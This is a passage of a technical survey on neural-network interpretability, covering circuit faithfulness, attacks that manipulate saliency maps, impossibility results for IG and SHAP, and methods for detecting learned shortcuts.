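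The faithfulness score also depends on how it is normalised. The original score for the name circuit was the ablated model's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting m(∅). By that formula, {h1} in network B under zero ablation recovers −6/2, or −300% of the output, instead of 33%.

### A shared benchmark

Methods can't be compared across papers if every study chooses its own ablation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, sets common rules for four tasks and five language models. One part of it tests methods that find circuits. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, and each method is scored by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). A method that captures most of the behaviour with a small circuit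 therefore scores higher than one that needs a large circuit.

The best circuit finders in the original comparison were attribution methods and methods that use optimisation to choose which components to keep. In the shared task, entrants did well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effect on the model was unstable. Arora and colleagues report that RelP, the method they used to find small circuits of neurons, is the best attribution method on this benchmark. These rankings hold for the benchmark's own ablation rules. A method also has an advantage if it optimises a circuit under the same kind of ablation used to score it.

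The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result. The researcher changes that result inside the model and checks whether the answer changes as expected. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search, which learns the location from labelled examples, did best, and that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. The comparison between distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders is uneven, because sparse autoencoders learn without labels. In the shared task, entrants improved considerably on these results with methods that used nonlinear functions.

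### Tests with a known answer

All the tests so far infer the right answer from an intervention. To test maps, researchers can instead plant the answer in the images, as Shah and colleagues did with the digit block in BlockMNIST. Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, so they also tested the effect of blanking out the other block. This second step matters because, among Hooker and colleagues' 16 artificial features, the ones that contained the label were not the same as the ones the model used.

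Walker and Ewetz used a weaker version of this test on text. They asked questions that require several pieces of information from the prompt and measured whether a map covered the sentences containing them. The test is fair to the extent that the model used those sentences. If the model answered from memory or guessed, a correct map would score badly.

Human intuition is an even weaker check on faithfulness, and a poor substitute for a planted answer. Basu and Chakraborty validated their test on four cases in which gradients had picked "a" over words like "gorgeous", and it gave all four a win rate of 0%. But when they compared win rates with words that people had marked as the reasons for an answer, using about 400 examples for each of three models, they found practically no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value).

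For tracing, the equivalent is a network whose weights someone has set to carry out a known algorithm, so that each neuron's job is known. Networks A and B are tiny examples. At (3, 1), the right answer is h1 alone for network A but both neurons for network B, so a tracing method that returned {h1} for both networks would fail the test.

When a designer builds an algorithm into a network's weights, nobody needs to check that the network uses it, because the weights contain nothing else. But this kind of network is also much tidier than a trained one, with no interference weights, no half-learned alternatives, and no polysemantic neurons unless the designer adds them. If a method fails on such a network, that is strong evidence against the method, but success doesn't show how well it would work on a trained network.

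### Comparing a map with a circuit

We can compare a map and a circuit when both predict the result of the same intervention on the same output. For example, we can set x1 to 0 in network A, starting from the input (3, 1). IG from (0, 0) gives x1 a score of 3, which predicts an output of −1. The circuit {h1}, with h2 held at zero, predicts 0, because h1 switches off. The true output is 1. The circuit is closer but still wrong, despite its perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness, because removing x1 switches on h2. No ablation at (3, 1) could have revealed this.

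Published results rarely allow a direct comparison between input maps and neuron circuits. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues tests different attribution methods on the same hidden components, with the same replacements and the same output, so it can show which methods find better circuits, but it doesn't include input maps. We also can't compare a retained signal of 0.79 for two words with a faithfulness near 1 for 200 neurons, because the two scores have different zero points. The word test compares the prediction with the model's answer to an empty input, while the neuron test compares it with the output of a model in which every unit is ablated. In addition, 20% of a sentence isn't equivalent to any particular number of neurons. The replacement score of an attribution graph is even less comparable, because it is calculated from the graph's own edges and involves no intervention.

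## Manipulated explanations and proven limits

In network A, the circuit {h1} had perfect scores but still gave the wrong answer for an untested intervention. Researchers have also produced such failures on purpose, by changing an explanation completely while keeping the network's answers the same, and have proved that some explanations can't support certain conclusions. The fault may lie in the method, in the test used to approve the explanation, or in the conclusion a reader draws from it, and each needs a different remedy.

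### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to compensate. If a first-layer neuron has weights w and bias b, and every input x becomes x + m, a new bias of b − w·m leaves the neuron's sum unchanged:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin is a shift of this kind. Both networks have the same weights and produce the same output for every example, so Kindermans and colleagues argue that the two maps should match too. They call this requirement input invariance.

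Suppose someone adds 10 to every value of x1 in network A, so that (3, 1) becomes (13, 1), and changes the biases of h1 and h2 to −10 and 10. The output is still 2 and the gradient is still (1, −1), but gradient times input changes from (3, −1) to (13, −1). Integrated gradients (IG) from the baseline (0, 0) changes to (−8.67, 0.67), which reverses both signs. The baseline (0, 0) now corresponds to the old input (−10, 0), where the output is 10. Moving the baseline to (10, 0) restores the original IG scores.

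Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and the same values shifted to between −1 and 0 for the other. Both networks classified 98.3% of the images correctly. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input, IG with a baseline of zero and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did not. IG with a black baseline also gave identical maps, because the researchers defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifts with the inputs. Its maps differed when they added a pattern of checkered boxes to the inputs instead of a single number.

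One can even choose a shift that produces a desired map. For gradient times input, the shift is m = s/∇f − x, where s is the desired map and the division is pixel by pixel. For example, m = (−3, −6) gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 5 in network A. The input (3, 1) becomes (0, −5), and multiplying by the gradient gives (0, 5). Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat as the desired map and limited the shift to 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and IG with either baseline.

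The gradient times input method is itself at fault, because it has no setting the user could change to correct the problem. Integrated gradients fails because of the baseline the user chose. Most people would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar manipulation could go unnoticed in audio or text.

### Small changes that move a map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and searched for small changes to an image that would alter its map as much as possible without changing the network's classification. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as it could, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In one example, the network still recognised a lorry, but the map now highlighted a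 cloud above it.

They ran the first two attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs, using gradient maps, IG and DeepLIFT. The largest change they describe to a pixel value was 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. Even when they randomly added or subtracted 8 at every pixel, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, and the deliberate attacks reduced that share much further. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

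The overlap exaggerates how much random noise visibly changes a map. If every high score moved to a neighbouring pixel, the overlap could fall to zero while the map looked almost the same. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps, whereas attacks on the centre of mass changed it most.

Network A shows how a map can change this much without any error in the method. The gradient is (1, −1) at (2.01, 2) and (−1, 1) at (2, 2.01). Each input differs by only 0.01 between the two points, and the output is 0.01 at both. IG from (0, 0) also switches signs, from (2.01, −2) to (−2, 2.01). Both maps are correct, because raising x1 raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each image, and that the sensitivity itself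 is fragile.

They blame this fragility partly on the number of pixels. When every pixel changes by a tiny amount in the most harmful direction, the effects add up. For a model g(w·x), where g is a nonlinear function, a change of ε per pixel moves w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,000 equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, that sum is about 387, so a change of 0.01 per pixel moves w·x by almost 4. But this model is too simple to explain the attacks on maps, because its gradient is always a multiple of w. The whole map becomes stronger or weaker, but the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Changing the ranking requires several neurons that respond to different patterns.

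### Curvature and smoothing

An attacker can also choose the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an image x̃ near the original x that minimises

‖h(x̃) − t‖² + γ · ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, t is the map the attacker wants, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. They attacked 100 images for each of six methods, including the gradient, IG, guided backpropagation and LRP. In one case, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. The network's classification never changed, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures.

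Their explanation starts from the set of all inputs that give the same output, which is like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient points uphill, at right angles to the contour. Where the contour bends sharply, moving a short distance along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. For instance, the function max(x1, x2) equals 2 at both (2, 1.99) and (1.99, 2), but its gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) because the contour has a corner between them.

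ReLUs create such corners. A smooth substitute, softplus, rounds them off:

softplus(s) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βs))

The larger β is, the closer softplus comes to a ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that if n(x) is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby inputs p and q on the same contour of a softplus network

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ β · C · (distance from p to q along the contour)

where C depends on the weights. The proof assumes that the gradient doesn't come too close to zero. The distance along a winding contour can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images can still have very different maps.

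As a remedy, the bound suggests computing the map with softplus and a small β, around 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. We can write max(x1, x2) as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). With β = 1, its smoothed gradient is about (0.502, 0.498) at (2, 1.99) and (0.498, 0.502) at (1.99, 2), so it no longer turns suddenly between these points. For a single ReLU neuron, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that softplus smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, while softplus needs one forward and one backward pass.

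In their experiments, lowering β restored the original map of a manipulated image. Direct attacks on the smoothed methods were considerably weaker but still had some effect. Softplus smoothing also loses implementation invariance because it changes the neurons. The functions ReLU(x) and ½·ReLU(2x) are identical, but with β = 1 their smoothed slopes at x = 1 are 0.73 and 0.88.

Another defence is to use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. In *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021), maps from Bayesian networks were considerably more stable than those from ordinary networks, even when the attack targeted the map. This defence doesn't help someone who has to explain an ordinary network already in use.

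### Manipulating the weights

Anyone who controls a network's weights can manipulate its explanations without changing the inputs. Geirhos and colleagues did this by adding circuits to InceptionV1 that replaced its feature visualisations. Rewriting a network can also change its circuits. Network B, a rewrite of network A, gives the same output over a wide range, but {h1} is no longer a perfect circuit in it.

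A manipulated visualisation misrepresents how the neuron responds to photographs. The change in the circuit, by contrast, is real, because network B also uses h2, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the network now behaves differently.

### A proof about IG and SHAP

Even without an attacker, attribution scores may not contain the information a user wants. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies two tasks in which a user sees one input's attribution and wants to know how the model behaves when that input changes slightly. In algorithmic recourse, the user wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result, such as a higher chance of a loan. In spurious feature detection, the user wants to know whether the output responds at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

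The theorem applies to methods, including IG and SHAP, that have the sum property and a form of linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

Even in a model with one input, an attribution that satisfies the sum property doesn't determine how the output responds to small changes in that input. The attribution must equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever happens in between. With an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, the function ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 2, so its attribution is 2. A function that rises from 0 at the baseline to 3 at x = 2, then falls to 2 at x = 3, also has an attribution of 2. Yet raising x slightly from 3 increases the first output and decreases the second. Functions that behave identically near the input can also have different attributions,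 since x − 1 equals ReLU(x − 1) near 3 but has an attribution of 3.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, a rich enough class of models contains a model that has both. The class is rich enough if it includes functions that follow the chosen behaviour near the input and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The result also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

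They state the consequence in terms of error rates. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the output rises or falls. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models whose output rises, and sensitivity its lowest chance over all models whose output falls. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives the right answer with probability 0.5, whether or not the true answer is "rises". Always answering "rises" is right with probability 1 when that is the true answer and 0 when it isn't. No rule based on IG or SHAP scores can guarantee a better combination of these two probabilities.

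Requiring a guarantee to hold for every model is very demanding, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. One of their examples is the family of curves a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If n is 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for baselines like this one between 25% and 50%. The error rate depends heavily on the baseline, and would be about 2% if 0.8 were the only one.

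They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. To find the correct answers to both questions, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then compared those answers with the scores. IG and SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test used individual pixels, but most users look at whole regions, so the experiment doesn't show that a highlighted region is uninformative.

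### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits users who see only the scores. Someone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the output. In network A at (3, 1), setting x1 to 2.9 gives 1.9 and setting it to 3.1 gives 2.1, which answers the recourse question for a change of that size. This works because it measures the model's behaviour near the input, whereas IG and SHAP combine that behaviour with behaviour at the baseline or on the way to it.

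For spurious features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random queries are enough. They assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. If the user varies the feature within a distance δ and looks for an effect of size ε, the chance of detecting the effect in n queries is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. There are no false alarms, because a model that ignores the feature gives the same output every time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. The method is therefore practical for checking a few named features, but not every combination of pixels in a photograph.

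### Where the limits don't apply

The theorem does not apply to narrower classes of models. In a linear model, a feature has the same effect everywhere, so most attribution methods describe the model's behaviour correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that simple methods did better on tabular data because the networks trained on it may have been nearly linear. The theorem also does not apply to some narrower questions. For small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether a differentiable model responds to a feature.

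IG and SHAP also remain valid for their original purpose, which is to divide the difference in output between an input and a baseline among the input's features. Both methods meet the two requirements in the theorem, so the result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. But a feature's score does not justify a claim about what would happen if that feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That may have been true, but a zero can also come from effects that cancel, as they do for IG in network A with the baseline (1, 3).

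Stability can conflict with recourse, which requires knowing which way to change the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose scores change continuously can fail to give the right direction near a boundary where it switches. In network A, that boundary is the line x1 = x2. With β = 1, the smoothed gradient at (2.01, 2) is only about (0.005, −0.005), although the true slopes are 1 and −1. Smoothing protects the map against manipulation there by removing most of the information about which way to change the input.

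*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns stability across models instead of inputs. It claims that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. One trained model may compute y = x1 and another y = x2, and both predict equally well. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, so retraining can change the ranking. The conflict disappears only if the ranking leaves the two features tied or unordered. Averaging scores over many trained models can produce such a tie, but the result no longer describes any one of them. A proof assistant has checked the core argument, which assumes only that equally good models can rank features differently. A ranking can therefore be faithful to a single model and still be a poor guide to which features matter in the data.

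### Several circuits for one behaviour

Layer tracing has a similar problem even within a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria for a good circuit leave only one explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false, and kept the networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

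They tested two strategies. One looks for a circuit and then interprets it. A circuit passes if it gives the same answer as the whole network on every input, and an interpretation passes if the logic gates it assigns to the neurons consistently match their activations. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, the researcher replaces the value of one step with its value from a second input, makes the same replacement in the corresponding neurons, and compares the outputs. A perfect match requires the outputs to agree on every such swap.

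Neither strategy gave a unique answer at any stage. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Even with only two candidate algorithms for XOR, Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for each in more than one place in the network.

With inputs of 0 and 1, network A also computes XOR. The neuron h1 is 1 only for the input (1, 0), and h2 is 1 only for (0, 1). Because the two neurons are never both 1, we could describe the output as either "h1 or h2" or "exactly one of h1 and h2". A swap can decide between these descriptions. If we run (0, 1) and copy in the value of h1 from (1, 0), both neurons are 1 and the output is 2. If outputs above 0.5 count as true, "or" is right and "exactly one" is wrong. In the trained networks, more than one algorithm was consistent with the results of every swap.

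Some of this ambiguity comes from the test Méloux and colleagues used, which required a circuit to reproduce the behaviour but did not require the behaviour to disappear without it. Testing for circuit completeness as well would rule out circuits such as {u} in the earlier example of two redundant neurons, u and v. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so any test has few chances to separate rival explanations. A larger network on a richer task would offer more chances, but it would also have far more candidate explanations, too many to list.

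Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts what the network will do or helps someone change it. Philosophers of science accept that several explanations can coexist when they serve different purposes or use different levels of detail. The explanations in these experiments can't be reconciled that way, because they had the same purpose and the same kind of detail but described different mechanisms. Still, if two mechanisms predict the same result for every intervention a user plans to make, the user can work with either. The choice matters when the plan goes beyond what the researchers tested. For example, an engineer who accepted {u} as the circuit might switch off u to remove the behaviour, but v would keep producing it.

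## Finding a shortcut that a model has learned

A model can pass a test for the wrong reason. If all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, a classifier can tell the two professions apart by "he" and "she". It will keep answering correctly as long as the test data follow the same pattern. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut or a spurious signal, and relying on one is commonly called "Clever Hans" behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the facial expressions of the people questioning him.

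Finding a shortcut is a good task for comparing input maps with layer tracing, because users can check the answer by removing the suspected feature and seeing whether the output changes.

### A tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers for the 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC photographs. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which describes small patches of the image, summarises the descriptions separately for eight overlapping areas, and applies a linear classifier to the summaries. It isn't a neural network. The two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

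Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps for a horse picture highlighted the horse and rider for a neural network, but the bottom left corner for a Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

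The map showed the researchers where to make these edits, and the edits prove that the classifier used the shortcut. The tag had gone unnoticed for years in a widely used benchmark, and test scores couldn't reveal it because the test pictures had tags too. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

Looking at maps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also grouped them automatically. Their method, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), shrinks the LRP map of each image in a class to a grid of 20 by 20 values and links each map to the ones most similar to it. Let W be a matrix with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of

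L = D − W

equals the number of groups that have no links between them. With four maps and only two links, between maps 1 and 2 and between maps 3 and 4, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. A weak link of 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes them to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The jump after the second value still indicates two groups, and SpRAy looks for such jumps. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L.)

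The Fisher vector maps for horses fell into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other signs of show jumping. Clustering the photographs themselves didn't separate the tagged ones.

The researchers already knew about the tag, so a shortcut found in the convolutional network is better evidence that SpRAy can find unknown ones. That network needs square inputs, and the software padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, but SpRAy revealed it, and changing the padding then strongly affected the output. This test matters because the maps came from the LRP rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which can lose information about the class. SpRAy compares maps position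 by position, so it is probably best at finding shortcuts that recur in the same place.

### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a shortcut to test both saliency and attribution maps and the people who use them. They put every bird in their training set on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. When given pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, the trained network sorted 97% of them into the matching class, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

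One study compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. A second ideal map weighted the background using the map that the same method produced for the background without an animal. Compared with this map, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. It is easier to score well on the second comparison because it mainly measures whether the background's map stays the same when an animal appears.

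Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps can reveal this kind of shortcut, but participants in their study made limited use of the maps. The researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model with the shortcut, they were 2, 2 and 3 respectively. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

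A harder test is whether maps help when nobody has thought of the shortcut. A small model shows why this is difficult. Let x1 be the evidence for a horse and x2 be 1 if the picture has a tag and 0 if not:

y = x1 + 4·ReLU(x2 − 0.5)

For a tagged horse picture, (1, 1), the output is 3, and IG from (0, 0) gives (1, 2), so the tag gets the larger attribution. For an untagged picture, (1, 0), the gradient and IG are both (1, 0), which is correct but shows no trace of the shortcut. Tracing hidden neurons on the untagged picture also misses the shortcut, because the tag neuron is inactive and ablating it changes nothing. The weight of 4 is present whatever the input, and the neuron's top examples would all be tagged pictures, but someone would have to pick out that neuron among thousands of others.

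In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To confirm that a model used the signal, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to that class, and measured the share that switched to that class. They called the model faulty if the share exceeded 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

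The attribution methods often highlighted a visible tag when it was present, but they did so for normal models too. The table shows how similar the maps of tagged images were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

| Method | Bone age: faulty model | Bone age: normal model | Dog breeds: faulty model | Dog breeds: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
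| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| IG | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely than the faulty model's did. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. One possible reason is that a tag has sharp edges, which some of these methods emphasise whatever the model has learned. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

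To simulate an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that the faulty model and a normal model produced for images without the signal. When the signal was a tag, the similarity between the maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was at least 0.64. On the researchers' scale, 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity, so those maps did differ. But a user usually has no normal model to compare with, and a difference between two models' maps doesn't reveal what the shortcut is.

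They also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only one of the two groups knew about possible shortcuts. The median rating of the faulty model was 4 in both groups with predictions alone, and 3 in both with SmoothGrad maps. The maps may have made participants more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject the model. A one-point difference is hard to interpret, because informed participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model 4 and the normal one 3.

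Later work has tried to give users better maps or something easier to judge than a map. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a known shortcut, following the 2020 design, and used faithfulness tests to choose a method before debugging. A noise-averaged, squared version of IG did better than ordinary IG. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked whole concepts as spurious. A list of concepts can reveal an unsuspected shortcut if the shortcut is on the list, but with only six debugging sessions, the study can't show how often users would notice. *Playing the Network Backward* cites 2023 work by Pahde and colleagues that uses attributions both to reveal spurious behaviour and to correct it.

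### Gender in a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used layer tracing to remove a shortcut from a text classifier. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, gender matched profession perfectly, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well by detecting either one.

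The SHIFT method starts with sparse autoencoders trained on the model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. It estimates how much each autoencoder feature affects the classifier's output, using ten-step integrated gradients (IG) on the hidden units with zero as the replacement value. It keeps the features with the largest effects. A person then examines what activates each feature and what it promotes, and decides whether it is relevant to the profession. SHIFT ablates the features judged irrelevant. Researchers can then retrain the classifier without them.

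Marks and colleagues tested the result on balanced data that included female professors and male nurses. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal on this balanced data. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of profession and gender with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
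| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Best neurons to ablate | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Best features to ablate | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing bases its answer only on how closely a text matches a list of named concepts. The methods in the two "best" rows choose what to ablate using balanced, labelled data instead of human judgement.

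If the four groups are equally large, the first two columns can also be used to calculate accuracy separately for people who fit the training pattern and those who did not. This is because a correct profession prediction also counts as a correct gender prediction for people who fit the pattern, but as a wrong one for the others. The original classifier was right about 99% of the time for people who fit the pattern and 24% for those who did not. After SHIFT, the figures were about 92% and 84%. So ablation corrected most of the errors caused by the shortcut, but also removed some useful information, part of which the classifier recovered in retraining.

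SHIFT seems to beat the best features chosen with labels, with 76.0% accuracy on the worst group against 62.9%. But if the groups are equally large, the figures in that row can't all be right, because another group would need an accuracy above 100%. The comparison with neurons is also open to the objection Arora and colleagues raised about earlier circuits, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in the model's activations, including the outputs that attention and MLP layers write to the residual stream.

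This method uses human judgement instead of labelled counterexamples, so its results depend on how good that judgement is. Crowdworkers rated autoencoder features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, but even a clear feature can be hard to classify. A feature that responds to words about childbirth, for example, could be related to both gender and nursing. Marks and colleagues also set up the shortcut themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how often someone who hadn't thought of gender would remove the same features.

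The autoencoders' features may also miss a shortcut, since their reconstructions left out 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) rebuilt the circuit for a profession classifier on the same model, using autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, but its diagrams still include error nodes, which represent the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

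### Maps and internal features on the same fault

The horse and profession experiments can't show which approach is better, because one used images and the other text, and the Fisher vector classifier has no hidden neurons to trace. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues allows a closer comparison. It tested the maps and TCAV, a method based on hidden activations, on the same planted faults. TCAV takes example images of a concept, finds a direction in a hidden layer that represents it, and measures how a class score depends on that direction.

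When given the tag or stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the faulty model's reliance on it and was less prone to false alarms than the maps. Like the maps, it had trouble with the blur. Participants who saw TCAV results gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 if they didn't know about possible shortcuts and 2 if they did. This informed TCAV group was the only one to reject the faulty model. The result favours using internal features to check for a suspected shortcut, but TCAV doesn't follow the computation from layer to layer, and it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

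Clustering may help layer tracing find unsuspected shortcuts, as SpRAy does for maps. Arora and colleagues automatically group neurons by the input tokens they depend on and the output tokens they affect. They combine the two similarities with a harmonic mean, so the score is high only when neurons are similar in both respects. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the method found groups of neurons responsible for harmful medical advice after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Changing the activations of these groups changed the model's behaviour. With this method, a person would read a few dozen groups instead of hundreds of neurons, but would still have to choose the number of groups.

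### Running an audit

An audit can start with cheap tests and go on to layer tracing only if they leave a question open.

1. State the suspected cause and the output it should affect, such as "a source tag raises the score for horse". This takes no computing, but it does take someone who knows which features are legitimate. If nobody has a suspicion, cluster the maps of a whole class, which needs one map per image and a person to inspect the groups. Go on once there is a prediction that a test could prove wrong.

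2. Draw a map for inputs that contain the suspected feature, and for the class it should favour, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend. A gradient or LRP map takes one backward pass per input, while IG usually takes 20 to 300. A few dozen maps are enough to show whether the feature stands out repeatedly. Don't drop the suspicion because it doesn't, especially if the feature is a blur or something else without a clear location.

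3. Change the input in both directions, by removing the feature where it occurs and adding it where it doesn't. This takes two runs of the model per example, plus the work of editing. Add an unrelated patch of the same size to other copies, to check that the model isn't just reacting to an unfamiliar image. If the feature changes none of 100 representative examples, it probably affects fewer than 3% of such cases, and the audit of this suspicion can end. If the effect is large and the owner can clean the data and retrain, the audit can also skip to the last step.

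4. Trace the hidden units if the owner needs to repair the existing model, or if the feature is hard to edit out of the input. Use inputs on which the shortcut is active. Scoring neurons in every layer takes one backward pass per input with RelP. Ten-step IG needs ten passes for each layer, because it can't score a unit in the same passes as the units that depend on it. Reading the results takes much longer, and training a new transcoder can take thousands of GPU hours. Stop adding units when the remaining ones have little effect on the output. If most of the effect comes from error nodes, try neurons or another dictionary.

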